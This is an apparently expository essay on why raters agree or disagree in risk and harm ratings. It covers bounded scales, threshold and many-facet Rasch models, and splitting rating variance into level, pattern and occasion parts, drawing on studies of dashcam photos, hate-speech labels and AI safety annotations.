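Two operators chosen at random gave the same grade only about half the time. In 24 of the 40 showings, the operators used at least four of the five grades between them. They were unanimous in only one showing, and they disagreed about that clip when they saw it again. They agreed more about very healthy and very impaired hearts than about those in between, a pattern also common in risk ratings.

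The numerical estimates did not follow the pattern. Their standard deviation for a clip averaged 8.3 percentage points, and Cole and colleagues saw no sign that it was smaller for the strongest or weakest hearts. The average estimates ranged from 24% to 68%. Even the lowest was nearly three standard deviations above 0%, so the ends of the scale could hardly have restricted anyone's answer.

This is a good comparison because the same people made both judgements about the same clips at the same time. If extreme hearts were really easier to judge, the numerical estimates should have been closer together too. Cole and colleagues suggest that the operators agreed on extreme hearts because the scale had no further grades to choose. Nearly all the operators called one heart severely impaired, but if a "super-severely impaired" grade had existed, some might have chosen it, which would have lowered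 the agreement.

That explanation works better for weak hearts than for healthy ones. The scale had a grade above normal, "hyperdynamic," which operators could have used for a normal heart they thought was exceptionally strong. The agreement about healthy hearts is probably due more to the "normal" category, which covers a broad range of ejection fractions.

The evidence is also limited because there were only twenty clips, and only a few showed hearts near either extreme. Operators disagreed more about poor images (the correlation between image quality and the standard deviation of the estimates was −0.62). If the extreme hearts happened to have worse images, that could have hidden a real tendency to agree about them.

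The study also asked people to judge heart function rather than risk. Ejection fraction is a physical quantity that other methods can measure, and operators know what an estimate of 40% means, whereas a risk rating of 4 out of 10 has no such fixed meaning. The study therefore can't establish how much of the consensus about dangerous scenes is made by the scale. But it does show that agreement at the ends of a five-grade scale can disappear when the same people use a scale that extends well beyond their answers. If everyone picks the top level of a five-level risk scale, they agree that the danger is high, but they may still disagree widely about how high.

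### Are the two ends alike?

More of the agreement may be real at the safe end than at the dangerous end. Haqiqatkhah points out that some floors belong to the thing being measured. Nobody can smoke fewer than zero cigarettes a day, so non-smokers who all answer 0 really do smoke the same amount. Similarly, the probability of an accident can't be less than zero, and people who rate the juggler 0 may all think that nothing bad will happen.

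The dangerous end has no such natural limit, at least for severity. A car about to hit a child and a coach full of children about to go over a cliff would both get 10 out of 10. Raters who think the second scene is far worse can't show that on the scale, so unanimous ratings of 10 could hide more disagreement than unanimous ratings of 0.

The limits of the scale can't explain why agreement with the AI model in the navigation study fell from 87.2% for safe scenes to 61.3% for high-risk ones. "Safe" and "High Risk" are at opposite ends of the scale, so people could disagree with either rating in only one direction, and the limits favored agreement equally in both bands.

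However, these figures measure how often the 20 members of the public, who gave 300 assessments of 45 images, agreed with the model, not how often they agreed with one another. If everyone who saw an image the model rated "High Risk" had rated it "Moderate", they would have agreed with the model 0% of the time and with one another 100% of the time.

The model's errors make this a real possibility. The model, Qwen-VL, answers questions about hazards in an image, and a formula combines the answers into a risk score. In tests on a larger collection of images, *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* found that Qwen-VL failed to recognise an ordinary pavement in about three-quarters of the images that showed one. The formula treats walking off the pavement as one of the most serious hazards, so these false alarms push safe scenes into higher risk bands.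 People who rejected a "High Risk" label may simply have noticed that the model was wrong.

Showing people the model's answer first could also have had the opposite effect, by encouraging them to accept it. In 96.7% of the assessments they chose the model's band or one next to it, which may partly reflect that encouragement. Comparing different people's answers for the same image would be a better test of whether they agreed about danger, ideally using new ratings collected without showing the model's band. Each image had between six and seven assessments on average, which is enough to compare the bands roughly but not to judge individual images.

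### Telling real consensus from artificial consensus

The simplest check is to plot each scenario's standard deviation against its mean and draw the half-circle that marks the limit. Few real scenarios will come close to the limit, so it helps to add a second curve showing the standard deviations that clipping would produce if people's true opinions were equally far apart for every scenario. If the points follow the second curve, the ratings are not evidence that people agree more at the ends. If the points near one end fall well below it, people probably agree more there.

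The plot needs large panels. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* describes a suitable collection, in which 200 to 300 people rated each of 105 motorway events. The standard error of each standard deviation would be only about 4% or 5% of its value. Scenarios in the middle of the plot are also useful, because clipping can't produce a small spread there. A mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would therefore be strong evidence of consensus.

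Relative indices are easy to calculate, but they can overcorrect. Wenzel, Ringwald and colleagues (2024) discuss them in *Neuroticism is Associated With Greater Affective Variability at High Levels*, part of a dispute about whether neurotic people's emotions vary more. They report that the relative index failed to remove the link between mean and spread in about half of the datasets examined in earlier work, and reversed it in about a third. They recommend against using the index.

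In the same dispute, the conclusion changed with the method. The average correlation between neuroticism and the variability of negative emotions was 0.28 when researchers used the ordinary standard deviation, but only 0.05 when they used the relative index. *Neuroticism may not reflect emotional variability* therefore suggested that the link might be an artefact of bounded scales. In *Emotional (In)stability*, Mader, Arslan and colleagues then used models that allow for clipping and concluded that the link does exist. A claim that people agree about extreme risks could easily be overturned and then restored in the same way.

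A longer scale reduces clipping if it extends past the old ends. Replacing a scale from 0 to 10 with one from 0 to 100 doesn't help if the end labels stay the same, because people who wanted to go beyond "extreme risk" still can't. Researchers could instead add levels past the old ends, or ask for a quantity with a wider range, such as the chance of harm. For instance, raters could choose between one in a thousand, one in a hundred thousand and one in ten million, all of which might be a 0 on an ordinary scale. If most raters still chose the same level, their agreement at 0 was probably real, but if their answers spread out, it came from the scale.

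If collecting new ratings is impossible, a latent-variable model can estimate how much disagreement the scale has hidden. The model assumes that opinions follow a particular shape, usually a bell curve, and treats an answer of 0 as "0 or lower". Fitting it gives the centre and spread that make the observed answers most likely. *Estimating the reliability and stability of emotional variability* (Schmukle, Buecker and colleagues, 2025) used models of this kind to correct for bounded scales. Related models for ordered categories can also estimate the thresholds between categories, which helps when the categories have unequal widths.

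These estimates depend on the assumed shape being right, and they become unstable when most of the answers are at one end. When Mestdagh and colleagues fitted a latent model to 95 people's ratings of their own self-esteem, the estimates for three people were so extreme that they changed the correlation between mean and spread from −0.03 to 0.77. For the juggler, a model would have to infer the opinions of eight viewers from the 1 and the 2 that the other two gave. If all ten had answered 0, the ratings would fit a narrow range of opinions just below zero and a wide range far below it equally well, and there would be no way to determine from them which was right.

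## What makes a scenario divide its raters?

Raters can't differ much about a scenario whose average is close to 0 or 10, because the scale ends there. But the scale's limits don't explain why one scenario with an average of 5 gets only 4s, 5s and 6s while another gets everything from 0 to 10. The simplest explanation is that all raters see the same amount of danger and differ only in how much of it they tolerate.

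### The threshold model

Suppose raters can answer only "safe" or "dangerous". Each has a personal threshold, and says "dangerous" when the danger of the scenario exceeds it. If a share p of raters say "dangerous", the chance that one randomly chosen rater says "dangerous" and a second says "safe" is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the chance that two raters disagree is

2p(1 − p)

This is zero when everyone gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 50% when raters split evenly. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, p depends only on how many standard deviations separate the scenario from the average threshold:

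| Danger above the average threshold | Share who say "dangerous" | Chance that two raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

Scenarios below the average threshold are as likely to cause disagreement as those equally far above it, but most raters call them safe. Nearly all the disagreement therefore comes from scenarios within about two standard deviations of the average threshold.

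The number of scenarios that divide raters depends on how much the raters' thresholds vary. For example, a scenario might have a danger of 60 on an underlying scale from 0 to 100, while the raters' average threshold is 50. If their thresholds have a standard deviation of 5, two raters disagree about the scenario 4.4% of the time. If the standard deviation is 20, they disagree 43% of the time. A company's trained reviewers could therefore mostly agree about a scenario that divides the public.

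On a scale with several levels, each rater has a threshold for every boundary between levels, and disagreement peaks near those boundaries. Raters may all agree on a scenario in the middle of a wide "medium" category but split on one at the border between "medium" and "high". Under this model, raters who disagree should mostly choose neighbouring answers, unless their thresholds vary so much that one rater's "low" overlaps with another's "high".

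It also makes a prediction about pairs of raters. If a strict rater flags 40% of scenarios as dangerous, a lenient one flags 25%, and only their thresholds differ, then the strict rater must have flagged everything that the lenient one did. They disagree about 15% of the scenarios, always in the same direction. If the lenient rater also flags some scenarios that the strict one calls safe, something else is going on. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, a study of AI models as raters, separates the two parts with an identity:

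total disagreement = difference in flagging rates + 2 × smaller one-sided disagreement

In the example, suppose that 5% of all scenarios are flagged only by the lenient rater. Total disagreement is then 15% + 2 × 5% = 25%. When *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adjusted the thresholds so that the models flagged equal shares of people, the models still disagreed about roughly one person in five. Different thresholds explained much of the original disagreement, but not all of it.

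The same reasoning works for three human raters. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) added a new annotator to two experienced ones. The new annotator labelled 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the experienced ones labelled 30.0% and 24.7%. If the three had differed only in their thresholds, they would all have agreed on the 24.7% of items that the most lenient annotator flagged and the 33.3% that the strictest one didn't, or 58% in total. They actually agreed on 39%. The different flagging rates made disagreement unavoidable on at least 42% of items, and the annotators disagreed on another 19% for some other reason.

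However, one-sided disagreement is weaker evidence for the threshold model than it looks. If one rater flags 95% of scenarios, almost anyone else's list will fall inside theirs, even if the two disagree sharply about which scenarios are worst.

### Estimating danger and severity together

The threshold model has a practical problem, which is that nobody knows the true danger of each scenario or the threshold of each rater. The many-facet Rasch model estimates both from the ratings. "Facets" are the things that influence a rating, here the scenario and the rater, and the model places them on a common scale. If θ is the danger of a scenario and τₖ is a particular rater's threshold between scores k − 1 and k, then

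(probability of score k) / (probability of score k − 1) = exp(θ − τₖ)

When the danger equals the threshold, the ratio is 1, so the rater is equally likely to give either score. Suppose a scenario has a danger of 1, and two raters have thresholds of 0 and 2 between scores 3 and 4. The first is about 2.7 times as likely to answer 4 as 3, and the second is about 2.7 times as likely to answer 3 as 4. If the danger is 5, both are more likely to answer 4 than 3, by factors of about 148 and 20. Unlike the simple threshold model, this one allows for chance, so a rater can give the same scenario different scores on different days.

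In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) used the model on ratings of potential harm. They split AI-written answers to veterinary questions into 4,068 separate claims, such as the recommended dose of a drug. Three veterinary students or practitioners rated each claim by how much harm could result if it was wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 ("no clinical consequence") to 5 ("direct patient harm"). With so few raters per claim, a harmless claim can get a high average because all three happened to be strict. The raters' assignments overlap, so the model can estimate how strict each rater is and correct for it.

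Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings was 0.467, which is fairly low. The raters' thresholds differed substantially, and the researchers conclude that people used the scale differently rather than inconsistently. They point out that each rater's scores fitted the model well, and that the reliability of the ordering of raters from lenient to strict was 0.99. (The reliability for the claims was 0.76.)

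This evidence is less decisive than it seems. A good fit means that a rater's scores were about as random as the model predicts, and it predicts considerable randomness near a threshold. The reliability of 0.99 means that the study measured the differences between raters precisely, which is easy when each rater scores many claims. The differences in overall severity were still small, and raters differed more in where they placed individual thresholds. The model also assumes that all raters share the same underlying order of danger, so if two raters ordered the claims differently, much of that disagreement would look like random error.

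### Scenarios near a boundary

If closeness to a boundary divides raters, disputes should cluster between neighbouring categories. Three people labelled each HateXplain post "normal", "offensive" or "hateful". *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found that for 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), the raters were split only between "offensive" and "hateful".

The paper treats this as a concentration of disagreement at the boundary between the two labels. The concentration is modest, because a third of the disputes would fall at this boundary if all three pairs of labels were equally common and no post got all three labels. The other 545 disputed posts each had at least one vote for "normal", so most disputes were at least partly about whether the post was harmful.

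The disagreement rate also varied by label: 67.9% for offensive posts, 50.5% for hateful ones and 35.5% for normal ones. The threshold model predicts the highest rate for the middle label, "offensive", because a post there can cross a boundary on either side.

When people disagree about how harmful an AI response is, they also tend to choose neighbouring answers. Ford and colleagues found that disagreements were most common between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and that people hardly ever chose opposite ends of the scale for the same response. But most responses got the lowest rating, so it isn't surprising that most disagreements involved it.

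Comparing pairs of items gives a cleaner test, because people can say which of two items is riskier without setting a threshold for "dangerous". In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to score the risk of images, user requests and AI responses from 0 to 100. Five people then compared 600 pairs of items, with ties allowed.

| Gap between the model's two scores | Same order as the model | Tie | Opposite order |
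|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

For the closest pairs, people who didn't call a tie agreed with the model 55% of the time, barely better than chance. For the most distant pairs, they almost always agreed with it, so they must also have agreed with one another about most of those pairs.

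The top row is harder to interpret. People may have disagreed with one another about the close pairs, or they may have agreed that the model ordered them wrongly. Either way, differing thresholds can't fully explain the disputes, because the task didn't involve thresholds. People evidently find it hard to tell similar amounts of danger apart, which would add to disagreement near a boundary even if everyone had the same threshold.

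### When closeness is not the reason

The demolition video got ratings of 0, 10 and a range in between, which closeness to a boundary doesn't easily explain. When ratings are that far apart, the raters have probably judged different things.

Raters may disagree because they filled in missing information differently. Under the guidelines that Kartáč and colleagues gave their raters, the claim "The maximum dose tested was 8 mg/kg" should get a 1 on its own, because it only describes how a study was done. If the same answer also states that no dose caused side effects, the claim should get a 4, because a vet would read the two together as "safe up to 8 mg/kg". A rater who saw only the first claim and assumed the second would rate it three points higher than one who assumed nothing. Kartáč and colleagues avoid this by telling raters to read all the claims together.

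*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on toxic comments, describes a similar problem with comments shown without context. One rater may read a harsh comment as an unprovoked attack, while another reads it as a reply to an insult. The survey cites an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which people changed their judgements of most comments after seeing the context.

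Raters can also disagree when they have all the information, because the cues in a scenario can conflict. If someone quotes an insult in order to condemn it, the words suggest harm but the purpose doesn't. According to Zhang and colleagues, some raters think such a comment should count as toxic because it contains toxic words, whatever the writer's aim. Others call it toxic because they scan for trigger words to save time, and might not if they read it properly.

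Traffic scenes presumably have the same problem. A car that has just cut in may be very close but already pulling away, so the gap looks dangerous while the relative speed looks safe. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* trained a neural network to predict how perceived risk changes during motorway scenes. Signs of an approaching conflict, such as closing speed, made up 58% of the influence on the network's predictions when risk was medium and rising, but 43% when it was medium and stable. This suggests that a cue's importance depends on the moment, but the percentages describe a network's predictions of typical ratings, not differences between people. There is little direct evidence that scenes with conflicting cues divide raters more than other scenes do.

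### Likelihood, severity and what the question leaves out

Likelihood and severity are a special case of conflicting cues, and simple arithmetic shows which scenarios they should divide. Suppose each rater scores both from 0 to 10 and takes a weighted average. One gives severity a weight of 0.8 and likelihood 0.2, and the other does the reverse. The gap between their ratings is

(difference in severity weights) × (severity − likelihood)

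If a crash is both very likely and very serious, say 8 and 8, both raters answer 8. If its likelihood is 2 and its severity is 8, the first answers 6.8 and the second 3.2. The average is 5, so the scenario looks middling. Different weights can therefore produce the familiar pattern of agreement at the ends and division in the middle, even if the raters agree about every fact and nobody is stricter overall. They also predict that a scenario with a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 5 will not divide raters, whereas the threshold model treats the two middling scenarios alike.

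The video study by Xiang and colleagues can't test this prediction, because each participant rated only one video, and estimating how a person weighs two factors requires many ratings from that person. But severity had much more weight than likelihood for the typical viewer (0.770 against 0.299), so people who imagine accidents that differ in severity should give quite different ratings.

Asking about likelihood and severity separately may not solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts rated AI responses on both, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.914. The paper concludes that the experts didn't really distinguish them in practice. That is plausible, although the correlation would also be high if the responses most likely to cause harm would also cause the worst harm.

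Questions often don't say which outcome raters should consider. Xiang and colleagues asked people to rate "the riskiness of this driving situation" without saying what might go wrong. Viewers predicted that something would happen in only 61 of the 189 responses to the shortened videos. The viewers who gave those 61 responses presumably had different outcomes in mind from the rest when they rated the risk. Viewers who also saw the incident rated the riskiness 4.61 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.01 for those who didn't.

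An unstated time span can matter even more. Suppose a worn tyre has a one in 5,000 chance of bursting on any trip, and the driver makes 500 trips a year. The tyre then has about a 10% chance of bursting during the year. A rater thinking about the next trip and one thinking about the next year could agree on every detail and still reasonably give very different ratings.

Raters can disagree even about a clip of a few seconds that they have just watched, because one may rate its most dangerous moment and another its average danger. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* compares two clips from motorway scenes. In one, the car follows another closely throughout, and both the peak and the average risk are 5.41 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the other, the car in front brakes suddenly and the danger soon passes, so the peak is 5.11 but the average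 is 2.78. Someone who rates the peak and someone who rates the average would agree about the first clip but differ by more than two points about the second.

The study shows that without an instruction to rate the most dangerous moment, raters would have a choice that matters a great deal for some clips and not at all for others. It doesn't show that people split in this way, because participants were given that instruction, which should have prevented it. The averages also come from the study's reconstructions, which were fairly accurate in nine simulator events where drivers had reported their sense of risk continuously.

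Raters can also misunderstand what they are supposed to judge. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed 350 conversations with a chatbot, each of which 123 people had rated for safety. The instructions were to judge the chatbot's response, but some people seem to have judged the whole conversation, because they marked it unsafe when the user wrote something harmful and the chatbot responded safely. Others thought the chatbot should have refused or corrected the user instead of changing the subject, and the instructions didn't make clear whether changing the subject was good enough.

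A single vague word can also divide raters. One question in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* was how well a response handled "boundaries". One expert gave 332 of 360 responses a 2, while another spread their ratings over 3, 4 and 5. When the second expert gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. Adding two points to all the first expert's ratings would bring the numbers closer, but it wouldn't show which responses that expert considered better, because nearly all of them got the same rating. The two experts may well have interpreted "boundaries" differently.

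### Telling the causes apart

When one rater gives a scenario a 3 and another gives it a 7, the scores alone don't show whether the raters imagined different facts, weighed the same facts differently or understood the question differently. The most direct way to find out is to change what the raters read and see whether their ratings change.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) distinguishes the uncertainty that individual raters feel from disagreement between raters who may each be quite sure. It proposes that researchers add context to scenarios with a lot of uncertainty, and that raters discuss scenarios with a lot of disagreement and write new guidelines. This is sensible, although a rater can feel sure only because they haven't noticed an assumption they made.

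Adding context can also make ratings converge when nobody has misread the scene, because it can move the scene away from the boundary between "safe" and "dangerous". This problem also affects the example of the pedestrian who turns out to be waiting for a taxi. Suppose all the raters understood the original picture in the same way, and the danger they saw was exactly at their average threshold for "dangerous". Half of all pairs of raters would disagree. If the caption then made the scene seem two standard deviations safer, only 4.4% of pairs would disagree.

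A better test is to add a caption that makes clear what is happening but leaves the average rating about the same. If the ratings still move closer together, distance from a boundary can't be the reason. A second group should also rate the original scene without the caption, because scenarios chosen for their large spread tend to show less of it when they are rated again. If the ratings stay scattered with the caption, the raters may have different values, or the researchers may have supplied the wrong information.

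Asking raters for their reasons can reveal misreadings that the ratings alone don't show. The people who labelled HateXplain also highlighted the words behind their answers. For posts that had split between "offensive" and "hateful", *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* measured the overlap between two people's highlights by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference well within chance. Some people highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

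This makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for most of the splits, and it fits the idea that people have different thresholds for hate. But two people can highlight the same insult when one thinks it is a joke and the other thinks it is sincere, so matching highlights don't prove that they read the post the same way. According to the paper, three annotators per post are too few to separate lasting differences in thresholds from random error.

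Stated reasons are also unreliable more generally, because people often don't know how they reached a decision and make up an explanation afterwards. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each person's rules from their labels. Their method lists each conversation's features, such as whether the user makes a false claim or the chatbot changes the subject, and searches for simple combinations that predict when that person will answer "unsafe". To test the method, they told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and it found the difference.

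The method can show that a rater tends to answer "unsafe" when the user is abusive, but not why. A rater who misread the instructions would give the same labels as one who understood them and thought that a friendly response to abuse was itself unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues call the first a failure to carry out the task and the second a difference in values, and the two need different responses. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the rater, or clarify the instructions and collect new ratings.

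Having the same people rate the same scenarios again, without seeing their earlier answers, separates stable differences from momentary ones. If two raters swap answers the second time, their first disagreement was probably noise. If they repeat their answers, the disagreement is real, but it could still come from different thresholds, different assumptions or a misunderstanding, since any of these can last from one rating to the next.

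Raters can also review their disagreements together. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people answer detailed questions about what Reddit comments implied, such as who a comment was about and whether it described something good or bad. The annotators then looked at one another's answers for 47 English comments, corrected their own mistakes and classified the remaining disagreements.

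Many of the disagreements came from mistakes or from answers that were compatible. For example, one comment discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was a punishment from God and criticised President Erdoğan for abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded that Muslim Turks had been harmed, and another recorded that Erdoğan had behaved badly. Both were right because they had described different parts of the comment. All three annotators originally gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings that the annotators all considered defensible, and few were impossible to reconcile.

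The result is weaker for whole statements, which combine the answers to the separate questions. Agreement on those rose from 4% to only 43%. The annotators also judged their own disagreements, and they may have been generous in deciding whether a colleague's answer was compatible with theirs.

Most importantly for risk ratings, Schouten and colleagues included only comments for which the annotators had already agreed on the opening questions, including whether the comment might be toxic at all. The 47 comments therefore include none that had split the annotators on that question, where different thresholds would matter most.

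## How much of the spread comes from the raters and how much from the scenario?

If one rater gives higher ratings than everyone else, the spread increases for every scenario, including those that everyone understands in the same way. A large spread may therefore come more from the raters than from the scenario. To check this, researchers split each rating into parts and measure how much each part varies.

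### Taking a rating apart

The usual model is

rating = overall mean + scenario effect + rater effect + interaction + occasion effect

The scenario effect is how much riskier than average the panel finds the scenario. The rater effect is how far this rater's ratings generally fall above or below the panel's. The interaction is how much higher or lower this rater consistently rates this scenario than the scenario and rater effects predict. The occasion effect is the part of a rating that changes when the same person rates the same scenario again.

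Each of the last three terms corresponds to a kind of disagreement. Two people have a level difference if one gives higher ratings than the other across all scenarios. They have a pattern difference if they order the scenarios differently, even if their averages are equal. A person has an occasion difference if they give the same scenario different ratings at different times.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe three kinds of variation in judgment, using the example of two judges sentencing the same ten offenders. One judge may be tougher on average (level noise), the two may disagree about which offenders deserve the longest sentences (pattern noise), and either may be harsher on a bad day (occasion noise). They think pattern noise is often the largest of the three. The word "noise" implies that all this variation is unwanted, while "difference" leaves open whether anyone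 has made a mistake. "Noise" is a reasonable word for variation in prison sentences, because a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge happens to be available.

Three invented raters show how the calculation works. They rate three scenes from 0 to 100:

| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
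| Scene's mean | 16.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |

A and B differ only in level, like Ana and Ben in the earlier example, while A and C differ in pattern, like Ana and Carla.

The overall mean is 46.7. Scene 3 is 20 points above it, and C's ratings are on average 6.7 points below it, so the model predicts that C will give scene 3 a rating of 46.7 + 20 − 6.7 = 60. C actually answered 40, which leaves −20 for the interaction and the occasion effect together. Repeating this for all nine ratings and squaring the results shows that differences between scenes account for 68% of the variation in the table, differences between the raters' means for 13%, and the leftovers for 19%. (An estimate for raters in general would need a correction, which is large when there are only three.)

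The three scenes have standard deviations of 9.4, 12.5 and 20.5. Subtracting each rater's own mean from their ratings changes these to 0, 14.1 and 14.1. The raters differed on scene 1 only because B is stricter. The spread for scene 2 grows because B's strictness had brought B's rating close to C's. Differences in overall strictness can therefore hide disagreement about which scenes are riskier, as well as create the appearance of it.

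Subtracting each rater's mean is fair only if the raters saw the same scenes, or random samples of the same collection. Otherwise, a lenient rater who got the most dangerous scenes would look strict.

The interaction can also be large when two people rank the scenes in the same order. Suppose a fourth rater, D, answers 30, 40 and 50. D has the same mean and the same order as A but uses less of the scale. This counts as an interaction in the model, although most people wouldn't say that A and D see different dangers. Comparing raters' rankings first can help show whether a large interaction reflects different views.

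### Why one rating per person is not enough

The −20 left over for C on scene 3 is the sum of an interaction and an occasion effect, and one round of ratings can't separate them. C may really think scene 3 is safer than scene 2, or may have been distracted. A second round would help by showing whether C still rates scene 3 as safer than scene 2. Even a thousand more raters wouldn't solve the problem in a single round, because each would also give only one number per scene for two unknowns.

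The same logic works for a whole panel. Let S be the variance between scenarios, P the variance from pattern differences and O the variance from occasion differences. Level differences don't affect correlations, so if the raters are about equally consistent,

correlation between two raters = S / (S + P + O)

correlation between one rater's two rounds = (S + P) / (S + P + O)

Suppose two raters' scores typically correlate at 0.3. If each rater's two rounds also correlate at 0.3, then P is zero, and apart from level differences, the raters disagree only because each is inconsistent between rounds. If each rater's two rounds correlate at 0.8 instead, half the variance comes from stable pattern differences and a fifth from occasion differences.

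If the second round comes too soon after the first, people may remember their first answers and repeat them, which makes occasion differences look too small. A bad mood can also raise all of a person's ratings for an afternoon, and if both rounds take place that afternoon, the mood will appear in the model as a permanent level difference.

Even a lasting difference between raters' averages may not reflect different views about risk. Someone who ignores the pictures and always drags the slider to around 70 will have a high, stable average, but their ratings from the two rounds would hardly correlate. Repeated ratings therefore also help researchers find people who aren't judging the pictures.

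### Ordinary driving in Germany

The dashcam study by de Winter and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on whether one looks at individuals or averages. The researchers used 210 photographs from ordinary drives around Karlsruhe on one afternoon in September 2011, split equally among city streets, residential streets, and highways and country roads. Each participant rated a random 100 of them for 25 US cents. The researchers excluded 540 of the 1,918 responses, mostly because they came from an internet address that had already been used, which left 1,378 people and about 650 ratings per photograph.

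They then divided the participants into two halves and calculated each photograph's average rating in each half. The two sets of averages agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98. But one person's ratings typically had a correlation of only 0.41 with the whole group's averages, and even the most typical 1% of participants reached only about 0.75.

Both figures are right, because averaging hundreds of ratings removes nearly everything specific to one person or moment. The shared view remains, even if it was only a small part of each rating.

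The published figures allow a rough calculation of how small. (The paper itself doesn't report the results that follow.) Each half supplied about 326 ratings per photograph. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards from the correlation of 0.98 gives

single-rater reliability = 0.98 / (326 − 325 × 0.98) ≈ 0.13

The published correlation of 0.98 could have been rounded from anything between 0.975 and 0.985, so the reliability could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.17. This means only about an eighth of the variance in individual ratings came from agreement that some photographs were riskier than others.

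The photographs' averages had a standard deviation of 8.09 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and therefore a variance of about 65. If that is 13% of the total, the remaining 87% is about 435, and its square root is 21. So people's ratings of the same photograph typically had a standard deviation of about 21 points, more than twice the standard deviation between photographs. (The rounding allows anything from 18 to 23.)

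Both results can hold because the average of many ratings is much more precise than a single rating. A single rating typically differs from the group's average by about 21 points, more than twice the 8 points that separate the photographs. The average of 326 ratings has a standard error of only 21 / √326, or about 1.2 points, so an 8-point difference between photographs shows up clearly in the averages.

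If the ratings follow bell curves, two people rating the same photograph would differ by 24 points on average, while the average ratings of two random photographs would differ by only 9. The two halves of the group would agree 94% of the time about which of two photographs was riskier. One person would agree with the whole group only about 63% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

De Winter and colleagues used a computer model to predict the average ratings from the number of people in the picture, the apparent size of other road users and the speed of the camera car. The predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the averages, higher than that of 98.6% of the participants. A formula fitted to the group's averages has no personal quirks or lapses, so it can easily predict those averages better than individuals do without being better at judging danger.

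### Are the individuals unreliable or just different?

A participant's ratings can have a low correlation with the group's because the participant moved the slider carelessly or because they have a firm but unusual view of traffic. De Winter and colleagues kept only one attempt per participant, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The correlation of 0.41 therefore doesn't show that individual risk ratings are statistically unreliable, although they treat it as a sign of this.

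Squaring 0.41 gives an estimated correlation between two typical participants of 0.17. Both of these invented explanations fit that number equally well:

| | Mostly inconsistent | Mostly different views |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from the scenarios | 17% | 17% |
| Variance from pattern differences | 3% | 63% |
| Variance from occasion differences | 80% | 20% |
| Correlation between two people | 0.17 | 0.17 |
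| Correlation between one person's two rounds | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between two people, if each rates twice and averages | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The bottom row matters for deciding whether to ask each person twice. Doing so will make people agree noticeably more if they are mostly inconsistent, but will barely help if they mostly have different views.

Inconsistency may have been a large part of the spread. Participants typically took about four seconds per photograph, and few people would think hard about 100 photographs for 25 cents. But this is only a guess about their behaviour, and quick judgements can still be consistent.

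The share due to level differences is also uncertain. If everyone had rated all 210 photographs, a strict person would have raised every average equally and left the correlation between the halves unchanged. Because each person saw only 100, a strict person raised some averages and not others, so about half of the variance from level differences shows up in the calculation. The typical spread within a photograph may therefore be somewhat more than 21 points. Comparing the 0.98 with the 0.41 should show how much of that spread comes from level differences, but the rounding allows any answer from nothing to more than half.

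*Supplementary data for the paper 'Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes'* (2023) makes the raw ratings public, so anyone could calculate the level differences directly. Occasion differences are harder to calculate, but the repeat attempts that the researchers excluded might help if the files still contain them. A person who took part twice would have seen about 48 of the same photographs both times, though people who repeated the task for another 25 cents may have been less careful than other raters.

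The low reliability also reflects the choice of photographs, which showed ordinary driving and no crashes. Most photographs probably had average ratings between about 16 and 49 out of 100, so the set included almost nothing at the dangerous end of the scale. If a wider selection had raised the standard deviation between photographs from 8 to 25 points, while the standard deviation between people rating the same photograph stayed at 21, the single-rater reliability would have been 0.59 instead of 0.13. The study is good evidence that people disagree about ordinary traffic, but not that they would disagree when a car is about to hit a child.

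In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,669 ratings of how safe 494 images of British streets looked. Individual raters agreed about as little as those in the dashcam study, with a single-rater reliability of 0.138, and ratings of the same image had a standard deviation of about one point on a five-point scale. With only about seven ratings per image, the reliability of the mean was 0.54, compared with 0.99 for the full dashcam panel. Nearly all of that difference comes from the number of ratings.

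It is hard to tell whether a standard deviation of 21 makes a scenario divisive without knowing what is normal for the panel. In the dashcam study 21 was typical, so a photograph with that much spread was no more divisive than usual. The study had enough ratings to identify photographs with unusual spread, since the standard error of each photograph's standard deviation would be only about 0.6 points, but the published averages don't show which photographs those were.

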